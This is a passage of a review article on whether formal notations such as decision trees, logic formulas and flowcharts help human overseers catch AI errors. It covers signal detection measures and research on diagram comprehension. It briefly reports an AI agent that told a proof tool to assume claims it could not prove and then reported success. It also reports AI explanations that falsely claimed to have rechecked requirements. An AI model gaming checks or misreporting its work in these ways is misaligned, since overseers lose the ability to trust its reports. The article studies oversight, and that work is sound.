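# Do Formal Explanation Notations Help Human Overseers Catch AI Errors?

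## Formal notations, overseers and how error detection is measured

A formal explanation notation uses fixed symbols or shapes with defined meanings to show what a system does or why. Examples include logical formulas, decision trees, flowcharts and pseudo-code. Ordinary English is not a formal notation because readers can interpret its words in different ways. Engineers have long used formal notations to specify and check software. Developers now also show them to overseers, the people who judge whether an AI system's output or behaviour is acceptable. It is still unclear whether the notations help overseers find errors or mainly make them more willing to accept what they see.

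Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system by monitoring it and intervening when needed. They say good oversight can mean taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or working with it to achieve better results than either the person or the system would alone. Formal notations are mostly relevant to error detection.

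### One rule in four notations

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent may pay only invoices that match an order, and above 5,000 euros it also needs a manager's approval. As a logical formula:

```
for every x:  paid(x) → matched(x) ∧ (amount(x) ≤ 5000 ∨ approved(x))
```

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". A decision tree turns the same rule into questions with branches:

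```
Matches an order?
├─ no  → hold
└─ yes → At most 5,000 euros?
         ├─ yes → pay
         └─ no  → Manager approved?
                  ├─ yes → pay
                  └─ no  → hold
```

A node-link diagram shows items as points or boxes and relations as lines between them:

```
[order record] ─────┐
[invoice amount] ───┼──→ [payment decision]
[manager approval] ─┘
```

Pseudo-code is a program written for people to read:

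```
if no matching order: hold
else if amount <= 5000 or manager approved: pay
else: hold
```

The four are not equivalent. The formula limits payments but requires none, so an agent that never pays satisfies it. The tree and the pseudo-code give an action for every case. The node-link diagram shows only what the decision depends on, so it would look the same if the agent paid exactly the invoices that had no order. None of the four rules out paying the same invoice twice.

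### Two expectations

One expectation is that structure exposes errors, because whoever draws the tree has to give an answer at every branch and a reader can check each branch in turn. In prose, either of them can skip a difficult case.

The rival expectation is that formal structure leads to overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Symbols and neat boxes suggest that someone careful has already checked the work, and a reader who only half follows them may feel it is not their place to object.

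Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe the same split over AI explanations in general. Designers hoped that people who saw a faulty explanation would look harder at the answer. Most experiments had found no such benefit, and one proposed reason was that the mere presence of an explanation raises trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves argue that people often skip checking an explanation when it takes about as much work as doing the task, and that explanations help when they make checking easier. Their example is an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the calories of each ingredient. Checking that list is about as hard as guessing the total.

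The question is then whether a particular notation helps a particular reader. A decision tree with three questions makes a payment quick to check. But a page of nested formulas may take an accountant far more effort to read than opening the invoice would, and then it is easier to approve the payment without checking it.

### Verification and validation

An overseer might be doing verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, or validation, which checks that the specification, if met, gives what people actually want. The computer scientist Barry Boehm phrased these as the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?", which Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* repeats. The official definitions are easy to confuse. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the entry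 for *verification* refers to "specified requirements", and the entry for *validation* refers to requirements "for a specific intended use or application".

For the invoice agent, verification means checking that every payment had a matching order and, where needed, an approval. A program can do that from the payment log. During validation, somebody notices the double payments.

Machines are good at verification because a small program can mechanically confirm that each step of a proof follows by a permitted rule. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes this as well suited to AI, since a language model can propose any number of proofs and nobody has to trust them when the checker rejects any that fail. In Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), no person reviewed the proofs. Over five weeks, one researcher directed a group of AI agents that produced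 application code, a verified compiler and a processor design sent for manufacture, and he reserved human attention for "statements, designs, and rulings".

However, a proof tool establishes only that code agrees with its specification. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software at the German firm secunet. The proof tool verified 49,280 proof obligations (individual claims the code must satisfy), but defects remained. In one, the agent swapped two of the four values that must be combined in a fixed order to make session keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Nobody had specified the order as a property to prove, so every obligation passed, and the two computers appeared to connect until the first encrypted packet failed against an independent implementation. In another, an encoder always used two bits per number, which was correct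 only for the smallest version of the scheme.

Philipp concludes that people must review the specification against the standard, since the machine already checks the proof. His cases are weaker evidence that human readers find errors than this conclusion suggests, because tests exposed both of these defects. Human review did catch an agent that could not prove certain claims, told the tool to assume them, and then reported success.

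Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that validation can't also be given to a machine, because only the user can settle whether a specification is right. For example, someone who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Both readings are sensible, and only the person who asked knows which one they meant.

People who know what they want may still not notice that a formula fails to capture it. Lahiri gives an example that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", a formal specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. The invoice formula above has the same flaw. Automated testing found the flaw in Lahiri's example by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification still accepted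 them. A machine can therefore help with validation by showing people what a specification lets through, but a person still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Experiments with temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must happen and when, have given people this task directly.

### Understanding, finding errors, confidence and liking

Researchers who test a notation often measure one outcome and draw conclusions about another. A reader who can state correctly what a diagram shows may still not notice that something is wrong. How sure readers feel and whether they would like more diagrams of the same kind are also separate outcomes.

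*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well people work with AI that scores understanding of the work separately from its correctness. After submitting a piece of work, candidates lose access to the AI and answer questions about what they submitted. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes the work, even where the work is mistaken; candidates lose marks for the mistake elsewhere. The paper cites research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. The worry with overseers is the opposite, that someone could recite every branch of the payment tree and never think of double payments.

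How much people like a tool is also a poor guide to how well they perform with it, because the two sometimes match and sometimes don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment that forced people to think before relying on an AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In a small study that Lahiri reports, however, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code with a tool that asked them to approve or reject sample inputs and outputs. The rate of correct judgements rose from 40% to 84%, and most of the developers preferred working with the tool.

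Measuring error detection separately from trust takes little extra effort. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had participants judge whether each AI answer was correct, then rate their confidence, their trust and the explanation's helpfulness in separate questions.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

Describing how well a reviewer detects errors takes at least two numbers, because a reviewer who marks everything as wrong catches every error without distinguishing errors from correct work. Psychologists studying perception addressed this problem with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as the framework for studying how overseers detect errors.

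The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer marks as wrong. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer marks as wrong. The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold:

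d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0; z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive c means the person is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means they flag readily. The sign needs checking when comparing papers. Some authors omit the minus from the formula for c, as *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out, and in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative c means readiness to accept the AI's suggestions.

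In an invented example, a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, without a diagram and then checks a comparable set with one.

| | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct outputs flagged (of 80) | 16 | 8 |
| Hit rate H | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| False alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 78% |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| c | 0.42 | 0.90 |

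Without the diagram, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of 0.42. With the diagram, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 0.76 and a c of 0.90.

With the diagram, accuracy rose by four points even though the reviewer missed four more errors. The gain came entirely from eight fewer false alarms on the correct outputs, which are far more numerous. Sensitivity hardly changed (a drop of 0.08 is well within chance for counts this small), while the bias towards accepting roughly doubled. The diagram made the reviewer more lenient but no more perceptive, as the sceptics would expect. Reporting only accuracy would make the diagram look like a success, even though a reviewer who flagged nothing would score 80%.

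Presentation can also push the threshold the other way, making a checker quicker to report errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, not people, check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation was either right or broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the reviews shown always included one that revealed the breach. The experimenters varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checking, from none to a long account. Across the five models, the hit rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the longest, but false alarms increased. In the most affected model the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, though two of the five hardly changed. Half the recommendations were wrong, so that model's accuracy must have fallen from about 70% to about 50%, and anyone looking at accuracy alone might have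 concluded that long accounts make a checker miss errors. People may react differently, but the result shows that a fall in accuracy does not always mean the checker has become more gullible.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of bias only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, and yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether this holds. Small samples also cause problems because they make rates of 0 and 1 more likely, and z is infinite at both. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of flagged outputs and 1 to each total, so catching 4 errors out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90. With four wrong and four correct items per person, the size of the test therefore limits d′ to about 2.6, even for a flawless participant.

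### Why the share of wrong items matters

In this version of the example, the invented reviewer's two hit rates and two false alarm rates stay the same, and only the number of wrong outputs changes.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy without diagram | Accuracy with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.5% | 87% |
| 20% | 74% | 78% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |

The diagram appears to clearly help reviewers in the top row and hinder them in the bottom row. The lines cross where a third of the outputs are wrong. Two teams could therefore run the same experiment with different mixes of items and reach opposite conclusions, even if their reviewers did not differ.

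Experimenters often make half the items wrong. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four correct and four incorrect AI answers because, with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust everything are right most of the time and every kind of explanation seems to work. This design is sound for comparing explanations, but it is very different from a workplace where one output in fifty is wrong.

The difficulty goes beyond arithmetic, because a sensible overseer adjusts the threshold to how common errors are and how serious they are. Peh and colleagues give the best threshold as the ratio of correct to wrong outputs, multiplied by what is at stake in judging a correct output and divided by what is at stake in judging a wrong one. With 80 correct outputs, 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, the threshold is 4, so the best policy is to flag an output only when the evidence is at least four times as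 likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. For the reviewer without the diagram, whose d′ is 0.84, that policy gives the highest accuracy available, about 81%, but catches only about 2 of the 20 errors. If a missed error matters ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.4. The same reviewer, no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, should then catch about 19 of the 20 errors and wrongly flag about 60 of the 80 correct outputs.

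The right level of suspicion therefore depends on the job. A hit rate measured in a laboratory where half the answers are wrong probably overstates what the same people would catch where errors are rare, because they would have good reason to flag less. Sensitivity should change less between settings, provided people keep looking as hard when errors are rare, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If a study reports H and F separately, along with the share of wrong items, readers can at least redo the calculation for another setting.

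### Faithfulness

None of these measures is much use if the notation misrepresents the system. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually computes. Suppose the payment tree is meant to explain an agent, but the agent is a language model that in practice pays anything resembling past invoices from a familiar supplier. The two agree for months, until the agent pays a forged invoice that has a familiar name but no order behind it. An overseer who studied the tree and found it sensible was right, but the tree did not show how the agent made its decisions.

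Faithfulness matters when a notation is offered as a description of the system. A specification instead sets out what the system should do. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. The same diagram can serve as a description or a specification, and captions do not always make clear which is meant. Sometimes the program runs exactly the tree shown, so its faithfulness is not in question.

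With language models, it is usually uncertain whether an explanation reflects the computation behind the answer. Many models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text produced before the answer, and readers tend to take it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that a model can answer correctly even when its trace does not reflect its computation or make sense to a reader. The leading companies mostly show users a summary of the trace, which is one step further from the computation. Redrawing this text as a graph would make it easier to read but no more faithful to the computation.

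Readers also cannot be relied on to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with genuine ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, the most elaborate explanations for wrong recommendations falsely stated that the assistant had re-examined the requirement it had broken. Checkers still rejected nearly all of those recommendations, but they could see customer reviews on the page that contradicted the claim.

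## Theories of how people read diagrams and symbols

The decision tree and the pseudo-code for the invoice agent express the same rule, so a patient reader can learn the same things from either, but one may be quicker to use. Larkin and Simon (1987) explained why in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, and later work on notations often starts from their account.

### The same information at a different cost

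Larkin and Simon call two displays informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each one from the other. The displays are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. The tree and the pseudo-code are informationally equivalent, but the formula is not equivalent to them because it never requires the agent to pay anything. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2022) traces the distinction to a 1970s debate over whether the mind holds anything like pictures.

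In Larkin and Simon's account, a reader solves a problem from a display by searching for the relevant items, recognizing a known rule that applies to them, and using that rule to infer something new. They argue that diagrams mainly reduce the effort of search and recognition, while inference takes about the same effort in any format if the rules are equivalent.

Their first example is a physics problem with two weights, three pulleys and some ropes. The solver must find how heavy the second weight is if the system balances. They wrote the set-up as 25 short formal statements, such as "weight 1 hangs from rope p", and simulated a solver that reads down the list. It needed seven inferences and looked at items 138 times. They then indexed the same statements by location, as in a drawing, and had the solver read everything at one location before moving to a neighbouring one. It made the same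 seven inferences with almost no search.

In two steps, the solver had to confirm that no other rope held up a weight. It had to go through the entire list each time, which took 56 of the 138 looks. With a drawing, the solver only has to look at the weight, but this works only if the drawing includes every rope.

Recognition matters more in their second example, a proof that two triangles are congruent (the same shape and size). The problem describes the triangles only as formed by lines that cross, without mentioning angles. Before the program could use the rules of geometry, it had to add 78 items to its list, including points, line segments and angles. Those rules then added only 10 more. Larkin and Simon assume that a person looking at a drawing gets the equivalent of those 78 items "at essentially zero cost".

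Neither example involved human participants. The large savings also depend partly on the assumptions that the eye takes in a whole location at once and moves to the next with little effort. These assumptions are reasonable for a small drawing of pulleys but less so for a crowded page. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers repeated an earlier complaint that nobody clearly understood how pictures help people understand text, and extended it to learning and problem-solving with graphics in general. They suggested that the variety of graphical forms was part of the difficulty.

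Some evidence suggests that people find crowded diagrams hard to use. Alloy generates examples that satisfy a formal specification and draws them as node-link diagrams. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods*, studied 58 student projects from a university course that used such drawings, along with survey answers from some of the students. One student called the automatic drawings "essentially useless for more than 10 or so atoms" (items in the model). Others complained of overlapping lines and labels. These complaints are opinions, not measured errors, but students had built their own visualisations in 47 of the 58 projects, often because the automatic ones were too cluttered.

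Larkin and Simon also stress that a display helps only readers who have learned to use it. They note that Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same language, yet readers used to one alphabet struggle with a newspaper printed in the other. A chess expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares running up the board, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. A logician shown "A" and "A implies B" may see B immediately, while an accountant who has never studied logic has to work it out.

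Their list and diagram were both formal displays with fixed symbols, so comparing them shows the effect of layout, not of formality. Logical formulas and pseudo-code are laid out more like the list than the diagram, and this theory gives no reason to expect people to search them faster than well-organised prose.

### Hidden dependencies and hard mental operations

Thomas Green proposed the cognitive dimensions of notations in 1989, and he and Marian Petre developed them in a 1996 study of visual programming tools. The dimensions are a vocabulary for describing what a notation makes easy or difficult. Two of them relate directly to finding errors.

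A hidden dependency is a link between two items that a reader cannot see from both ends. Spreadsheets are the usual example. A formula shows which cells it uses, but someone looking at one of those cells cannot see which formulas use it. They might correct a number without realising that it changes a total on another sheet.

Hard mental operations are steps that the notation itself makes difficult, whatever the subject. Green and Petre suggest checking whether readers resort to their fingers or pencil marks to keep track. The invoice formula has this problem for an overseer who wants to know which payments would break it. The formula describes permitted payments, so the reader has to negate it, swapping "and" with "or" along the way:

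```
paid(x) ∧ (¬matched(x) ∨ (amount(x) > 5000 ∧ ¬approved(x)))
```

The sign ¬ means "not". A payment breaks the rule if it has no matching order, or if it is above 5,000 euros and has no approval. In the decision tree, a reader only has to find the two branches that end in "hold".

Improving a notation on one dimension often makes it worse on another. For example, drawing every dependency as a line removes the hidden ones but fills the page with lines. This makes the framework useful for discussing a design, but it does not predict how many errors readers will miss. *A Systematic Literature Review of Cognitive Dimensions* (Hadhrawi, Blackwell and Church, 2017) analysed more than 1,600 publications that cite the framework's main works. That many citations show that designers and researchers find the vocabulary useful, but not that the framework's predictions hold.

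### One argument as a list and as a diagram

Suppose the invoice agent justifies a payment with this argument:

1. The invoice bills 60 chairs at 120 euros each.
2. The invoice quotes order 318.
3. Order 318 is for 60 chairs at 120 euros each.
4. The manager approved order 318 in full.
5. The invoice comes to 7,200 euros, so it needs approval. (from 1)
6. The invoice matches order 318. (from 1, 2 and 3)
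7. The manager's approval covers 7,200 euros. (from 3 and 4)
8. The agent may pay the invoice. (from 5, 6 and 7)

In the node-link version, an arrow runs from each step to the steps that use it. The numbers stand for the full sentences, which a real diagram would print in the boxes.

```
         ┌───┐
1 ──┬───→│ 5 │───┐
    │    └───┘   │
    │    ┌───┐   │
    └───→│   │   │
2 ──────→│ 6 │───┼──→ 8
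    ┌───→│   │   │
    │    └───┘   │
    │    ┌───┐   │
3 ──┴───→│ 7 │───┘
4 ──────→│   │
         └───┘
```

An overseer who learns that the order record is unreliable will want to know which steps depend on step 3. In the list, they have to search steps 4 to 8 for references to step 3, which they find in steps 6 and 7, and then for references to those two, which they find in step 8. In the diagram, they follow the arrows from step 3 to steps 6 and 7 and then on to step 8, without reading steps 4 or 5.

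The diagram saves little work here, but it saves more as the argument gets longer. With 80 steps, a reader of the list must check 77 later steps to find the direct uses of step 3, while a reader of the diagram only has to follow the arrows leaving step 3. However, the Alloy students gave up at well under 80 boxes.

The numbered list has a hidden dependency in Green and Petre's sense, because each step shows which steps it relies on but not which steps rely on it. An author could fix that without a diagram by adding notes such as "used in 6 and 7" to step 3. If an experiment finds that a diagram has a benefit over a plain list, adding these notes to the list may therefore provide that benefit too.

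The overseer might instead ask whether step 3 is true, which means checking the order record to see whether it specifies 60 chairs at 120 euros. The diagram's layout makes no difference to this check. If the order was really for 16 chairs, the diagram still connects the false statement to its consequences as clearly as it would a true one.

Iris Vessey proposed the theory of cognitive fit in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables kept reaching different results. In her account, a format helps when it matches the kind of question the reader has to answer. A graph suits someone asking which supplier's charges are rising fastest, while a table suits someone who needs the exact amount paid in March. When the format and question don't match, the reader has to translate between them, which takes effort and introduces mistakes. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a subway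 map, which works well for planning a route but badly for judging distances.

### The choice of symbols

In 2009 Daniel Moody published the Physics of Notations, a theory with nine principles for designing a notation's symbols and the way they combine.

| Principle | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Semiotic clarity | Give each meaning exactly one symbol |
| Perceptual discriminability | Make symbols easy to tell apart |
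| Complexity management | Let people split large diagrams into parts and levels |
| Perceptual directness | Choose symbols whose appearance suggests their meaning |
| Visual expressiveness | Use the full range of colour, size, shape and so on |
| Graphic economy | Keep the number of different symbols small |
| Dual coding | Add text to reinforce the symbols |
| Cognitive integration | Help readers connect separate diagrams |
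| Cognitive fit | Provide different versions for different tasks and readers |

Moody, Heymans and Matulevicius (2009), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Visual Representations in Requirements Engineering*, applied six principles of visual notation design to i*, a notation for drawing who depends on whom in a planned system. They counted 27 kinds of relationship but only five visually distinct kinds of line. Small text labels distinguish relationships that share a line. i* shows the direction of a dependency by which way a letter D faces, but a D looks much the same facing either way. A reader could easily miss a reversed dependency, so they recommend ordinary arrowheads.

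The evidence for these principles is uneven, though Moody and colleagues describe them as evidence-based. They cite experiments in which splitting diagrams into parts and levels improved users' understanding by more than 50%, and others in which icons helped novices. Their support for graphic economy is less direct. They set the practical limit at about six symbols, citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller on how many categories people can reliably tell apart. In the experiments Miller reviewed, people identified single stimuli such as tones, whereas diagram readers can compare symbols side by side and look at a key. Moody and colleagues also proposed new symbols for i* without testing either the old or the new set on readers.

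Other researchers have criticised Moody's principles as vaguely worded and hard to apply in a repeatable way. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Van der Linden and Hadar (2016) examined 37 papers that used the theory. Most gave no reason for choosing it, and very few involved asking the notation's users what they needed. *A Systematic Literature Review of Applications of the Physics of Notation* (2018), their full review of 70 applications, found that most designers of new notations adopted the principles with little critical thought and reported few verifiable details.

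Moody had already defended his principles in a 2013 tutorial for OMG, the standards body responsible for the UML family of software diagrams. He argued that they rest on theory and evidence about how the visual system works rather than on common sense, experience or opinion. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he made them up, but a finding about perception still has to be tested with a particular notation's readers to show that it applies to that notation. Van der Linden and Hadar partly defend the principles by citing a study in which users of business process diagrams asked for much the same things that Moody recommends, though those users may simply have been asking for diagrams they like.

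Even a well-tested principle might not help people catch errors, because the theory's goal is cognitive effectiveness, which van der Linden and Hadar define as how easily people can read and understand diagrams. Moody and colleagues recommend icons partly because they make a diagram more likeable and less daunting, but that could be a drawback if it also makes overseers less inclined to object.

### Which errors a diagram should reveal

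Together, these theories suggest that a diagram will help readers catch some errors but not others. The table applies them to the argument about the chairs.

| Type of error | Example | Expected gain over the list |
|---|---|---|
| Broken link | Step 7 cites a step 9 that does not exist | Yes, the arrow starts from nothing |
| Cycle | Step 3 relies on step 7, which relies on step 3 | Yes, the arrows form a loop |
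| Missing connection | Step 8 does not cite step 7 | Yes, if it leaves a box stranded |
| False premise | Order 318 was for 16 chairs | Little |
| Omission | No step checks for an earlier payment | Little |
| Claim about every possible behaviour | "The agent never pays twice" | Little |

How much a diagram helps readers find cycles depends on what it replaces. In a numbered list where each step should cite only earlier ones, any cycle must include a step that cites itself or a later one, and a careful reader can look for that. A diagram should help more when the steps have no fixed order, as with definitions spread over several documents.

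A short program can also find every broken link and every cycle without a human reader, so the diagram is likely to help most with errors that overseers are least needed to catch. But to find a missing connection, somebody has to judge whether one step should depend on another.

Missing arrows are also harder to see than the table suggests. If step 8 fails to cite step 7, box 7 has no arrow leaving it, which looks odd. But if step 6 fails to cite step 3, every box still has an arrow in or out, and nothing looks wrong. The agent would then conclude that the invoice matches the order without using what the order says. Moody and colleagues make a related argument for grids, that an empty cell is easier to notice than an absent line. This would help with the chair argument only if the author had to write "yes" or "no" in every cell, since most pairs of steps have no direct connection and their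 cells would otherwise be blank.

A diagram of an example may reveal an omission better than a diagram of the argument, which has no box for a check that nobody thought of. Prasad and colleagues describe "bad instances", cases that satisfy the written specification but not what its author meant. One invoice with two payments attached would be a bad instance of the invoice rule, and an accountant could spot the problem in a picture of it without reading the formula. Someone or something still has to generate that example and show it to the accountant.

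Examples are less useful for confirming a claim about every possible behaviour. One picture of a double payment disproves "the agent never pays twice", but no number of pictures of single payments can prove it. A small decision tree can settle such a claim if it shows every case, as the payment tree does with its three questions. With 20 yes-or-no questions, a full tree would have more than a million endings. At that size, the reader needs a general argument, and Larkin and Simon expect the layout to help little with that kind of inference.

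These predictions are about sensitivity, and the theories predict little about response bias. If people avoid checks that take too much effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, a diagram might lead an overseer to check the connections, find them in order, and approve the payment without opening the order record. The hit rate would then rise for broken links and fall for false premises. An experiment on flowcharts or graphs of AI reasoning could therefore favour diagrams or count against them, depending on which errors the researchers planted.

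## Experiments on flowcharts, software diagrams and structured proofs

Researchers have tested ideas like these since the 1970s, when many programming courses taught students to draw flowcharts. A flowchart shows a program's steps as boxes and the possible paths between them as arrows. Most of the experiments measured how well people understood a diagram, and fewer tested whether people could find a planted fault.

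### The dispute over flowcharts

*Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming* (Shneiderman, Mayer and colleagues, 1977) compared programming students who had detailed flowcharts with students who did not. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in writing, understanding, debugging or modifying programs.

This overall result hid a difference between two universities, which Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) later described in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*. Purdue students, whose course emphasised flowcharts, did better at understanding and debugging when they had them, while Indiana students, whose course did not emphasise them, did worse. Training is the obvious explanation, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

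The charts also gave readers little new information. Shneiderman (1982) writes in *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation* that the charts had about one box per program statement, which made them longer than the programs, and that the students could read the program itself. A diagram with one box for every action in an AI agent's log would have the same weakness.

Another of Shneiderman and Mayer's experiments suggests that such copies can hinder programmers. Sixty students modified a 26-line program. Half had a five-line summary at the top, and the other half had notes throughout explaining each line or two. The students with the summary made better modifications and remembered more of the program.

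Shneiderman then reported a test of two other aids, pseudo-code and a diagram of how a program stored its data. His students gave 57 programming students a 223-line program that kept lists of items, and asked 15 questions about it. One group had only the program and a sheet of its commands, a second also had the pseudo-code, and a third had the diagram. The group with the diagram had the highest average on every question, even those about the order of steps, which only the pseudo-code described. The pseudo-code did not improve scores significantly. In a second experiment, information about the data helped more than information about the steps, whether presented as text or as a picture.

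Few students in the first of these experiments looked at the extra sheet until the experimenters reminded them to, and an overseer at work may have nobody to give that reminder.

Scanlan (1989), in *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode*, reached the opposite conclusion about flowcharts. Having noticed that his students strongly preferred them, he compared them with pseudocode on three algorithms of increasing complexity. The students had to work out which conditions would trigger a given action. With flowcharts they made fewer errors, answered faster, looked at the algorithm less and felt more confident. The difference was large even for the simplest algorithm, and according to the blog Modeling Languages, the time saved grew with the algorithms' complexity.

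Scanlan argued that flaws in the earlier research had hidden the benefit. He objected that Shneiderman's team had not measured response time and had used unstructured flowcharts, whose arrows can jump anywhere. In a structured flowchart, by contrast, each decision or loop has one way in and one way out.

| | Shneiderman and colleagues | Scanlan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Program with or without a flowchart | Flowchart or pseudo-code |
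| Type of chart | Detailed and unstructured | Structured |
| Tasks | Writing, understanding, debugging and modifying programs | Understanding conditional logic |
| Response time | Not considered | Measured |
| Result | No significant difference | Flowcharts better |

The two results are compatible. A chart can be quicker to read than pseudo-code and still add nothing for someone who has the program open. A faster format may also produce no more correct answers than a slower one if readers have plenty of time. Speed still matters to an overseer with hundreds of payments to review.

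Scanlan's finding about confidence is harder to apply to oversight. His students had good reason to feel more confident, because their task was to understand the chart itself and they understood it better. If a chart misdescribes an AI agent, the same clarity could make an overseer more confident in a false account. Scanlan did not test for this effect or ask anyone to find a fault.

### Restricted wording and branching layouts

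A flowchart differs from ordinary prose because it uses a fixed set of symbols and arranges them in space. *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, reviews experiments in which Curtis and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences. Curtis's team wrote program descriptions in ordinary prose, restricted language or symbols, and laid out each version as a sequence, a branching chart or a hierarchy. Professional programmers used the nine formats to understand, write, debug and modify programs.

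Prose did worst on most tasks. Restricted language and symbols were about equally good, and the layout made only a small difference. A branching layout helped on some tasks that required following the program's possible paths, but restricted language in a plain sequence was at least as good as the other formats for most tasks.

This is good evidence that pseudo-code helps with both debugging and comprehension. It also suggests that a formal notation can help because of its limited vocabulary, even without boxes or arrows. According to Shneiderman, the readers in a comprehension experiment with the same nine formats had no program text. That puts them in much the same position as an overseer who cannot inspect an AI system's code. But they were professional programmers who read restricted language every day, and an accountant checking the invoice agent might find prose easier.

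A notation also affects what its author writes down. In *Flowcharts versus program design languages*, software designers who used a program design language, a kind of pseudo-code, produced better designs than those who used flowcharts. The pseudo-code designs described the procedure in more detail, while the flowcharts contained more abbreviations and other ways of saving space. Shneiderman reports that readers found the two formats equally easy to understand. A reviewer could therefore find a flowchart clear but have less to check, because its author left out a condition that would not fit in the box.

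### Visual programs and the layout that experts read

Engineers use LabVIEW, a visual programming language, to control measuring instruments. Its programs are diagrams that look like electronic circuits. Green, Petre and Bellamy compared LabVIEW's two diagram notations for conditional logic with two text notations.

They asked forward questions, which give the conditions and ask what happens, and backward questions, which give an action and ask what conditions lead to it. Earlier experiments had shown that text in "if-then-else" form suits forward questions, while text in "do-if" form suits backward ones. The pseudo-code for the invoice agent is in if-then-else form. In do-if form it would be:

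```
pay   if: matching order and (amount <= 5000 or manager approved)
hold  if: no matching order, or (amount > 5000 and no approval)
```

An overseer who asks "When would the agent hold a payment?" can find the answer in the second line. With the if-then-else version, they have to find every "hold" and work back to the conditions above it.

The LabVIEW diagrams showed the same pattern more weakly, but readers took twice as long to answer with them as with text. Moher and colleagues repeated the design with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as a process runs. Two of their three Petri net notations did worse than text, and the third did not differ significantly from it.

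Scanlan's questions were also backward ones, yet his students did better with diagrams. This may be partly because a flowchart draws each path as a line that a reader can follow back from the action. Pseudo-code is also usually written in if-then-else form, which is poorly suited to backward questions. Researchers who want to show that a diagram helps should compare it with the text format that best suits the question.

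Petre and Green attributed much of the difficulty of visual programs to what they call secondary notation, the use of layout and other informal cues to show structure. They watched expert electronics designers and novice LabVIEW programmers at work. The experts recognised groups of components from their placement and chose their strategies fairly consistently. The novices seemed unaware of such groupings, and some changed strategy in the middle of a task. Because the two groups also worked in different fields, these differences can't be attributed to experience alone, but they fit Larkin and Simon's view that readers must learn to use a display.

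An expert can rely on placement only if the author put related items together on purpose. Software that draws an AI system's reasoning may position boxes just to avoid crossing lines. An experienced reader might then see a meaningful group where none exists, and a novice would probably miss one even if someone had designed it.

### Process diagrams, software models and risk tables

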